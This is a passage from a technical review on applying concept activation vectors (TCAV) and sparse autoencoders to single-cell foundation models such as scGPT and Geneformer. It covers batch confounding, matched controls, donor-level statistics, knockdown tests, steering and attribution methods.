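Averaging dilutes a response that involves few genes. If interferon moves the activations of 50 genes by 3 units and leaves the other 1,150 unchanged, the average moves by 0.125 units. The average also depends on sequencing depth when the input contains only detected genes, because deeper sequencing detects more of the weakly expressed genes.

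*Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (2026) averages scGPT's activations over cells instead of genes, which gives one list of 512 numbers per gene in each layer. A CAV fitted to these lists would separate groups of genes, such as a regulator's targets from other genes, but could not represent a state of the cell.

TCAV can be applied to Geneformer even though the model's input is a ranked list of genes. A conceptual sensitivity is the gradient of h, the part of the network after the chosen layer, and the ranking happens before that layer. The concept cells only need a forward pass through the model. The ranking is an obstacle for gradient-based attribution to the original counts, because a gradient cannot pass back through abrupt changes in order. For example, if two genes have scaled values of 4 and 1, raising the second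 to 1.1 does not change the list, while raising it above 4 swaps the two genes.

The same reasoning applies to scGPT's expression bins. It also explains how Yang and Mahony could test DNABERT-2, despite its discrete tokens, using the activations of the layer after its encoder. But to find out which genes move a cell along the CAV, the laboratory has to edit the input and run the model again.

### The batch trap

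Suppose the laboratory processed all the treated cells on Tuesday and all the untreated cells on Monday. In a layer with two activations, the interferon response shifts a cell's activations by (3, 0), and processing on Tuesday shifts them by (0, 4). The gradient of the "diseased" logit is (1, −1) in every cell.

The true direction of the interferon response is (1, 0), and a unit step along it raises the logit by 1. But the averages of the two groups differ by (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and the measured sensitivity is

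0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2

The TCAV score is 0, but it would be 1 for the true direction. The laboratory would conclude that an interferon response makes the classifier less likely to call a cell diseased, when the opposite is true. The usual checks make the result look more reliable. The two groups are 5 units apart instead of 3, so the linear classifier is more accurate on new cells from the same two days. Adding cells or refitting the CAV gives the same direction.

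Partial confounding reduces the sensitivity and, if strong enough, reverses its sign. If 80% of the treated cells and 20% of the untreated cells came from Tuesday, the averages would differ by (3, 2.4) and the sensitivity would be 0.16. The sensitivity becomes negative when the two percentages differ by more than 75 points.

Real experiments can have this design. *Identification of transcriptional programs using dense vector representations defined by mutual information* analyses blood-cell data from one interferon-treated sample and one control sample. Any difference in how the researchers handled the two samples is also a difference between treated and untreated cells. In this analysis, Harmony, a common batch-correction method, removed the variation between the two conditions. Batch correction in such an experiment can therefore remove the concept itself.

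Foundation models don't reliably filter out these effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found technical as well as biological signals in the activations of scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation, even before fine-tuning.

If treatment and day coincide completely, no calculation on these cells alone can separate their effects. Better experimental design can solve this problem. If the laboratory had also processed some untreated cells on Tuesday, their average would differ from Monday's by (0, 4). Subtracting this from (3, 4) leaves (3, 0), provided that the day affects treated and untreated cells equally. The laboratory could more safely process treated and untreated cells from every donor on both days and compare them only within a day.

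### Matching and negative controls

The controls for these problems are mostly inferred from how single-cell data behave and from practice with images, DNA and hospital records. They have not been tested as rules for single-cell TCAV.

The counterexamples should match the concept cells in donor, cell type, batch and sequencing depth. The laboratory can draw equal numbers of treated and untreated cells within each combination of donor, cell type and batch. Depth matters because, as Gilpin (2025) notes in *The cell as a token*, shallow sequencing leaves genes missing and adds sampling error to the counts. Discarding molecules at random from the more deeply sequenced cells makes the two sets comparable in depth. But if interferon changes the total amount of RNA in a cell, matching on depth removes part of the real response, so the score is worth computing both with and without this step.

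Where matching would leave too few cells, a regression can adjust for the differences. For each activation a, the laboratory fits

a = c + βt + γd + noise

where t is 1 for treated cells and 0 for untreated ones, and d is the logarithm of depth. The values of β for all the activations form the CAV. Without the depth term, the result is the pattern CAV. The regression can include donor, cell type and batch in the same way, but it has no unique solution if treatment and batch coincide. Yang and Mahony used a similar adjustment when they removed the effect of G and C content from their motif rankings.

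Depth and batch should also be tested as concepts. For depth, the laboratory can discard half the molecules in each untreated cell and fit a CAV that points from the thinned copies to the originals. For batch, it can compare untreated cells of the same type and donor from two days. These negative controls show how much an imperfect match could distort the result. In the batch example, the logit's sensitivity to the batch direction is −1, so a large imbalance can reverse the result. If the gradient were (1, 0), the logit would not respond to batch, and even complete confounding would only lower the measured sensitivity from 1 to 0.6.

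For concepts based on gene sets, random gene sets of the same size and similar expression are a better baseline than CAVs from random groups of cells. Against those CAVs, any gene set whose score varies with sequencing depth or cell type could look significant. For each interferon gene, the laboratory would draw a gene with a similar average level and a similar share of zeros. It would then score or edit the cells in the same way and repeat the analysis with, say, 200 random sets. If 10 of them gave TCAV scores at least as far from neutral as the interferon set, the p-value would be (10 + 1) / (200 + 1), or 0.055.

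The study that raised 717 genes in T cells used another 717 genes from the bottom of the same ranking as its control. These genes are probably easier to outperform than randomly chosen ones.

The laboratory should measure the CAV's accuracy on donors left out of its training, as in the test of scTab. A random split of cells can put the same donors in both the training and test sets, so the CAV can score well by picking up differences between those donors. With eight donors, the laboratory can fit the CAV's classifier on seven, test it on the eighth and repeat this for each donor. The diseased cells used for the TCAV score should also come from patients whose cells were not used to train the disease classifier.

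### Donors as the units of replication

Twelve thousand treated cells from eight people are closer to eight observations than to twelve thousand. Suppose the effect of interferon on the logit varies between donors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the logits of individual cells vary around their donor's average with a standard deviation of 2. If each donor contributes equally to the lupus data, the standard error of the average effect is

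√(0.5²/8 + 2²/12,138 + 2²/12,167) = 0.18

Treating the cells as independent leaves out the first term and gives 0.026, about seven times too small. Ten times as many cells from the same donors would hardly change the correct figure, but eight more donors would lower it to 0.13.

To test the interferon concept, the laboratory can fit one CAV for each of the eight donors and count how many of the TCAV scores are above 0.5. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side of 0.5, the probability of all eight falling on the same side would be 2/2⁸, or 0.8%. The probability of at least seven doing so would be 7%. With only five donors, even complete agreement would have a probability of 6%, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

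The diseased cells that the laboratory scores come from a second sample of people, the patients. If five patients contribute equal numbers of cells, a TCAV score of 0.8 could mean that 80% of each patient's cells respond, or that all the cells respond in four patients and none in the fifth. Scoring each patient separately distinguishes these cases.

Donor-level statistics do not protect against batch effects that coincide with treatment. If the laboratory processed the treated cells of all eight donors on one day and the control cells on another, all eight CAVs contain the same batch shift and can all give the wrong sign.

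### The same arithmetic in scGen

Single-cell researchers already use directions of this kind to predict the effects of treatments. In 2019, Lotfollahi and colleagues introduced scGen, a variational autoencoder that does this. The first use listed in its documentation is for a dataset with several cell types, one of which was measured in only one condition. For example, if the dataset has no treated monocytes, scGen can predict how monocytes would respond from the other cell types.

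It does so by adding a difference of means. *Adaptive resampling for improved machine learning in imbalanced single-cell datasets* gives the formula

zₚ = z_c + δ

where z_c is the latent representation of an untreated cell, δ is the average shift from untreated to treated cells, and zₚ is the predicted representation after treatment. The decoder then turns zₚ into gene expression.

Scaled to length 1, δ is a difference-of-means CAV in the latent layer. scGen takes the whole step and predicts expression, while TCAV measures how fast a logit changes at the start of the step. If the disease classifier took the latent variables as its input, the two would be related by

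h(z + δ) − h(z) ≈ |δ| S(z)

The relation is exact when h is linear. In the batch example, the interferon shift alone has length 3 and a sensitivity of 1, so treatment raises the logit by 3. The confounded shift has length 5 and a sensitivity of −0.2, so adding it lowers the logit by 1.

The length of δ is also a natural step size for methods such as RCAV, which need a finite step, because it matches the average shift in real treated cells. It may still be wrong for a particular cell type, because the size of the interferon response varies between types. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* models the shared direction and the type-specific size directly, and matched or outperformed deep models on four datasets. A wrong size affects scGen's predictions and methods that take a finite step, but not an ordinary TCAV score, which depends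 only on the direction.

scGen can also remove batch effects. The software library pertpy includes a version that offers both functions, with one column of the data table holding either the condition or the batch. The user's choice of label therefore determines whether the software treats a difference between two groups of cells as a response to predict or an error to remove. If every treated cell came from one batch and every untreated cell from another, the two labels would divide the cells in exactly the same way.

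## What studies of single-cell models show

No published study seems to have run TCAV on a model of single-cell gene expression, although a very recent one may exist. The closest examples are TPCAV, which Yang and Mahony built for models of DNA sequence, and the gradient scores that Bjerregaard and colleagues calculated for an autoencoder trained on mouse cells. Research on models that predict how cancers respond to drugs has a similar gap. According to *Trust me if you can*, a survey of such models, developers usually check whether the predictions fit known biomarkers, such as the BRAF mutations that make cancers more sensitive to MEK inhibitors. These checks cover only the model's output. The survey mentions TCAV and concept activation regions as automated methods that use the model's internal activations instead.

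The evidence about single-cell models is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from researchers who searched the same activations for concepts without using labels, or who compared the models' internals with the effects of real genetic perturbations.

### Finding directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. In the version that most single-cell studies use, the calculation for an activation vector a is

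u = ReLU(TopK(aW + b))

a ≈ u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + u_c d_c

Training sets the weights W, the constants b and the directions d. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so only a few of the c features are active for any input. Each feature has a fixed direction d and a strength u that varies between inputs.

A layer with two activations might have a list of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Describing the activation (3, 4) takes two features with only the first two directions, but a single feature of strength 5 with the third. The list can be much longer than the number of activations because describing each input takes only a few features.

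A feature's direction lies in the same space as a CAV, so an analyst could compute conceptual sensitivities along it. A TCAV user names a concept first and supplies examples of it, whereas an SAE produces thousands of directions that someone must then interpret. This can reveal a concept that nobody thought to test, such as the mucus-producing tumours that Gamble and colleagues' six concepts missed. But a laboratory interested in interferon may find that no feature represents it, or that several each represent part of it.

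In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues trained SAEs on the cell embeddings of scGPT and scVI. They used two collections of immune cells, the larger with 592,317 cells from 28 people. For most of the analysis, scGPT's SAE had 5,000 features, with 80 active per cell, and scVI's had 500, with 8 active per cell. On the larger collection, the features accounted for about 99% of the variation in both sets of embeddings.

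To find the genes behind a feature, the researchers took the ten cells in which it was most active. For each one, they found the three most similar cells in which the feature was inactive. They then copied one gene's value at a time from the inactive cell into the active one and recorded the drop in the feature's strength as that gene's score. For example, if copying *CD74*'s value lowered the strength from 4 to 2.5, *CD74* would score 1.5. Comparing similar cells keeps out the hundreds of genes that only distinguish broad cell types.

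Changing the highest-scoring genes weakened the features more than changing genes chosen by a standard differential expression test. This result is close to guaranteed, because the method selects genes by how much changing them weakens the features. The method can miss genes that substitute for each other, since changing either one alone may have no effect. An analyst could use the same procedure to check an interferon CAV by pairing each treated cell with the most similar untreated cells.

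One of the two ways Claye and colleagues interpreted the resulting gene lists was gene set enrichment analysis, a standard method that tests whether the genes of a known process cluster near the top of a ranked list. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, also automated the link between features and gene sets, with a tool called scFeatureLens. The weakness of this approach is that gene set databases are incomplete. Of the 8,000 genes in scVI's input, 5,113 had no assigned process in the database Claye and colleagues used.

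They also asked an immunologist to interpret 20 random features and 20 random neurons from each model, without revealing which were which. The immunologist found the features easier to interpret than the neurons, and the enrichment analysis led to the same conclusion. The two approaches sometimes described a feature at different levels. For example, the immunologist labelled one scVI feature "activated antigen-presenting cells", while the enrichment analysis matched it to NF-kappaB, a signalling pathway active in such cells. Nearly half of the features could not be interpreted with either approach. Because only one expert took part, it is unclear how often a second would have chosen the same labels.

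The last test was whether the features preserved information that a linear classifier could use. Claye and colleagues trained logistic regressions on scGPT's features and on its original embeddings:

| Task | Features | Original embedding | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type (7 types) | 86% | 87% | 14% |
| Cell-cycle phase (3 phases) | 49% | 48% | 33% |

The SAE lost almost no information, but there was little information about the cell cycle to begin with. Claye and colleagues suggest that the embedding may not encode the phase linearly. A simpler explanation is that the phase labels came from 97 marker genes, and only 8 of them were in the model's input. A CAV for cell-cycle phase would have failed the accuracy check, and better concept cells would not have helped if the model never received the relevant genes.

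Features also changed with the training data. When the researchers matched SAEs trained on the two collections, scVI's features agreed better than scGPT's. scGPT's inputs for the two collections had only 250 genes in common, which may explain much of the difference. In one matched pair, the two features shared none of their ten most important genes, but the genes belonged to the same family. A CAV could also change if its examples came from another atlas, so comparing CAVs from both is worthwhile.

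### Two atlases of features

Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of two models and found 82,525 active features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. Each SAE received the activations of one gene at a time, so these features describe genes in their cellular context. Claye and colleagues' features describe whole cells, which makes them closer to the CAVs that a disease classifier would need.

To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and looked for matches in five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. Depending on the model and layer, 29–59% of features had at least one significant match. One Geneformer feature responded most strongly to *RRM1*, *E2F1* and other genes involved in copying and repairing DNA. The rates were higher for Geneformer, but the two models' rates aren't directly comparable because Geneformer's SAEs were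 trained on a single leukaemia cell line, K562, and scGPT's on a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells.

Matches with cell types were even more common. In one layer of scGPT, 99% of the features were significantly more active in at least one type, so a match is weak evidence of what a feature represents.

Kendiukhov warns that linear probes may greatly underestimate what the models encode, because 99.8% of Geneformer's features did not align with the main axes of variation in its activations. But that comparison used only the 50 largest axes in each layer, and only a small share of several thousand well-separated directions can lie close to any of 50 axes. A CAV also does not depend on those axes, because a linear classifier trained on suitable examples can find a direction along which cells vary very little overall.

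Only 2–3% of Geneformer's features had a close match in the next layer, a result more relevant to TCAV. Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs from neighbouring layers of image networks were similarly inconsistent. An analyst testing several layers of Geneformer should therefore fit a new CAV in each one.

Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer uses its features by setting one feature at a time to zero in layer 11 and running the remaining layers. The model's logits score the possible genes at each position in the ranked list. For 50 well-annotated features, the median change in the logits was 2.36 times as large for genes that matched the feature's annotation as for other genes, and for one feature it was 114.5 times as large. Some of this difference is expected because the annotation comes from the genes that activate the feature most, and removing a feature has no direct effect on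 a gene where it was inactive. The test does show that the later layers respond to these feature directions.

The same test on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, so removing a feature typically affected unrelated genes about as much as related ones. But this result is hard to interpret because Kendiukhov had not kept the cells' expression values and gave every gene a value of 1 instead.

### Tests against gene knockdowns

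A match with a pathway database may mean only that the genes' expression levels rise and fall together. To look for signs of regulation, Kendiukhov used data from CRISPRi, a technique that lowers the expression of a chosen gene. The test covered 100 knocked-down genes in K562 cells, with 20 cells per gene. Forty-eight of these genes were transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, a database of gene regulation.

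Knocking down a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of the 100 cases. Kendiukhov then checked whether the features that changed were associated with each transcription factor's known targets, and found that they were for only 3 of the 48 factors. Retraining the SAEs on a wider mixture of tissues raised the number to 5, but three factors that had passed with the original SAEs failed with the retrained ones, so the gain may be due to chance.

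Kendiukhov concludes that the model has learned which genes occur together but very little about which genes control which. The result could have other explanations. TRRUST lists only a fraction of real targets, and an average of only 2.5 features changed per knockdown, so the test had little chance of detecting an association. Because the input cells had already responded to the knockdown, the test measured whether the features group a factor's targets together, not whether the model could predict the effects of losing the factor. Running the same test on the measured changes in expression would show how many of the 48 factors could have passed.

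In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed individual features and recorded the effects on features in later layers. About 53% of the linked features shared a biological annotation in the main Geneformer analysis and in scGPT. One chain in Geneformer ran from DNA damage to the arrest of cell division, as it does in real cells. But the direction of the effects matched CRISPRi data only 56.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

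Some researchers also look for regulation in attention weights, which determine how much each gene's token draws on every other gene's token, and interpret a large weight as a sign that one gene regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, tested whether the weights could predict which genes change after a knockdown. In K562 cells, Geneformer's weights reached an AUC of 0.704, almost the same as the correlation between the two genes' expression (0.703). The variance of a gene's expression alone reached 0.881. Combining the variance with the gene's average expression and its share of zeros gave 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004.

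The three simple measures describe only the gene that might respond, not the gene the experimenters knocked down, so they rank the genes in the same order for every knockdown. They succeed because changes are easier to detect in some genes than in others, whatever happens to the cell. A high AUC on this task therefore requires no information about regulation.

Gene rankings made with a CAV need the same comparison. Suppose an analyst fits a CAV to cells with a knocked-down transcription factor, then ranks genes by how strongly their predicted expression changes in the CAV's direction. A list of plausible genes would be unimpressive if ranking genes by variance alone gave much the same list. Bjerregaard and colleagues compared their gene ranking with one based on average expression, but variance may be a harder baseline to beat.

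Kendiukhov also switched off attention heads, the parallel sets of attention weights in each layer. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, an earlier version of the same study, reports that switching off the 50 heads that best matched known regulation lowered the AUC from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not significant. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, which was significant. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that this prediction depends on heads other than those that best match known regulation.

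The models may still contain information about regulation. Attention weights recovered some regulatory pairs from the databases, and computing them within groups of similar cells improved one measure of recovery by up to 1.85 times. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found further evidence in the activations. In kidney cells, measuring how close two genes lie in scGPT's layers raised the AUC for recognising known regulatory pairs from 0.505 to 0.627. The gain in lung cells was only 0.028.

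The improvement remained when only the transcription factor or only its target was new to the classifier, but fell to at most 0.003 when both were new. A model that had learned a general rule of regulation should have kept more of the improvement, so the signal may largely reflect which kinds of genes tend to be regulators or targets.

These studies share an author, and their knockdown tests mostly use one cell line, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated studies would. In a second cell line, the retinal line RPE1, attention did outperform correlation, with an AUC of 0.747 against 0.658, but variance outperformed both, at 0.866.

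### A readable concept without its mechanism

Suppose, for example, that a regulator R switches on two genes, T1 and T2, and all three have an expression level of 1. In ordinary cells their levels rise and fall together, so a model can summarise them by their average without recording which gene controls the others. If the "diseased" logit rises with this average, a CAV for this three-gene pathway will have a TCAV score of 1.

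Now remove one gene at a time:

| Gene removed | Average in the edited input | Average in a real cell |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.67 | 0 |
| T1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model treats the regulator and its target alike. In a real cell, losing R would also switch off T1 and T2, whereas losing T1 would leave the other two unchanged. The TCAV score correctly shows that the model uses the pathway to predict disease, but it would be the same if T1 controlled R, so it can't help a laboratory decide which gene to target with a drug.

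A linear classifier could separate cells with an active pathway from the rest without error using co-expression alone, so a CAV's accuracy does not show whether the model has learned the pathway's mechanism. To test for the mechanism, a laboratory would have to compare the model's response to an edited input with how cells respond to a real knockdown.

### Changing the output through a feature

Several groups have steered single-cell models, changing their predictions by moving activations along a feature's direction d. They replace an activation a with a + αd, where α sets the size and sign of the step, and run the remaining layers. Like scGen, steering takes the whole step instead of measuring the prediction's rate of change at a.

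*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, describes SAEs trained on one layer of the foundation model AIDO.Cell with blood-cell data. About 64% of the SAE features had significant biological annotations, compared with 34% for the original activations. Strengthening a feature linked to antiviral defence shifted predicted gene expression in one direction, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. *Steering single features*, a project journal on the same model, reports a similar result for a feature linked to the B-cell receptor, which B cells use to recognise foreign molecules.

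The workshop study also used an automatic search to find a combination of features that pushed CD4+ T cells towards the expression pattern of CD8+ T cells, a related type that kills infected cells. This is a harder test than turning a single programme up or down, because cell identity involves many genes. But the search selected features for their ability to produce this change, so some success was likely. The experiment also took place entirely inside the model, so it does not show that changing the corresponding genes would convert a real cell.

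The single-feature results are also somewhat circular. If a feature was labeled based on antiviral genes, and the model's output is the expression of those same genes, strengthening the feature should raise their expression. A separate classifier's "diseased" logit would be a more informative output, because the feature's label does not determine how that logit should respond.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, from the same conference, reports that steering selected features in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer reduced unwanted technical effects while preserving the main biological signal. This is good evidence that technical directions influence the models' outputs, so batch is a serious alternative to any biological explanation of a TCAV score. One could check a score by removing the batch features from the activations. If an interferon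 result then disappears, batch is a likely cause, although the removed features may also have carried some interferon signal.

An earlier version of the same study found that many features identified a cell type in several datasets but often did not combine the datasets into one general representation. A CAV for "T cell" from one dataset may therefore point in a different direction from one fitted on another. Pooling the datasets before fitting would hide this difference, so researchers should first fit a CAV on each dataset and compare them.

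### Questions for genes and questions for concepts

If a laboratory wants to know which genes account for one cell's prediction, it needs feature attribution. Two common methods are integrated gradients and SHAP. Both compare the cell with a baseline x⁰ and divide the difference in the logit among the genes. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the cell and gives gene i the score

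(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × (average of ∂h/∂xᵢ along the line)

SHAP instead switches the genes from their baseline values to their real values one at a time and averages each gene's effect over every possible order. Three genes can be switched in six orders, but the 1,200 genes in a typical scGPT input have far too many orders to try them all, so the software estimates the average.

The small classifier from the start, in which G1 and G3 act only when G2 is on, shows how the results compare. For a cell with all three genes on and a baseline with all three off, the "diseased" logit rises from 0 to 2:

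| Gene | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| G2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| G3 | −0.2 | 0 |

Each column adds up to 2. Both methods give G2 the credit, even though switching on G2 alone would leave the logit at 0. TCAV gives a sensitivity of 2 along the pathway neuron in every cell, but it does not identify G2 or divide the prediction among the genes.

Attribution can also identify a gene that nobody suspected, and it needs no concept set. Its results depend on the baseline, though, and a baseline with every gene off matches no real cell. Claye and colleagues use similar real cells instead, which is a sensible alternative. TCAV is more useful when the question concerns a state that has no agreed list of genes. A laboratory can define "the response to this drug" with treated and untreated cells, then measure how that concept influences the model's predictions for a whole class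 of diseased cells. Adding up gene scores would require first deciding which genes belong to the response.

In a concept bottleneck model, the developers choose the concepts before training and build the network so that its predictions pass through them. A user can then change a concept's value and see how the prediction changes. Guide Labs describes applying a generative model of this type, developed with researchers at Genentech, to liver cells given a low dose of a drug. Only some of the liver's stellate cells responded to the drug. By changing the concept values, the developers produced predicted expression profiles that resembled those of real stellate cells that had responded to a high dose, although the model had seen no responding stellate cells in training.

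TCAV could show that a response logit rises along a dose direction, but it can't predict the expression of every gene after the change. A bottleneck model, however, requires concepts defined in advance and training data that contain them.

*Structured and interpretable patient embeddings from Single-Cell Foundation Models* describes SCOPE, a method that builds a bottleneck on top of an existing foundation model. SCOPE takes the model's cell embeddings and learns how cell types and chosen concepts are distributed across patients. This avoids training a foundation model from scratch and describes each patient in terms a biologist can check. The paper applies SCOPE to breast cancer data. But SCOPE is still a new model, so if a hospital's existing classifier labels a patient's cells as diseased, SCOPE's concepts may describe the patient well without explaining why the classifier made that prediction.
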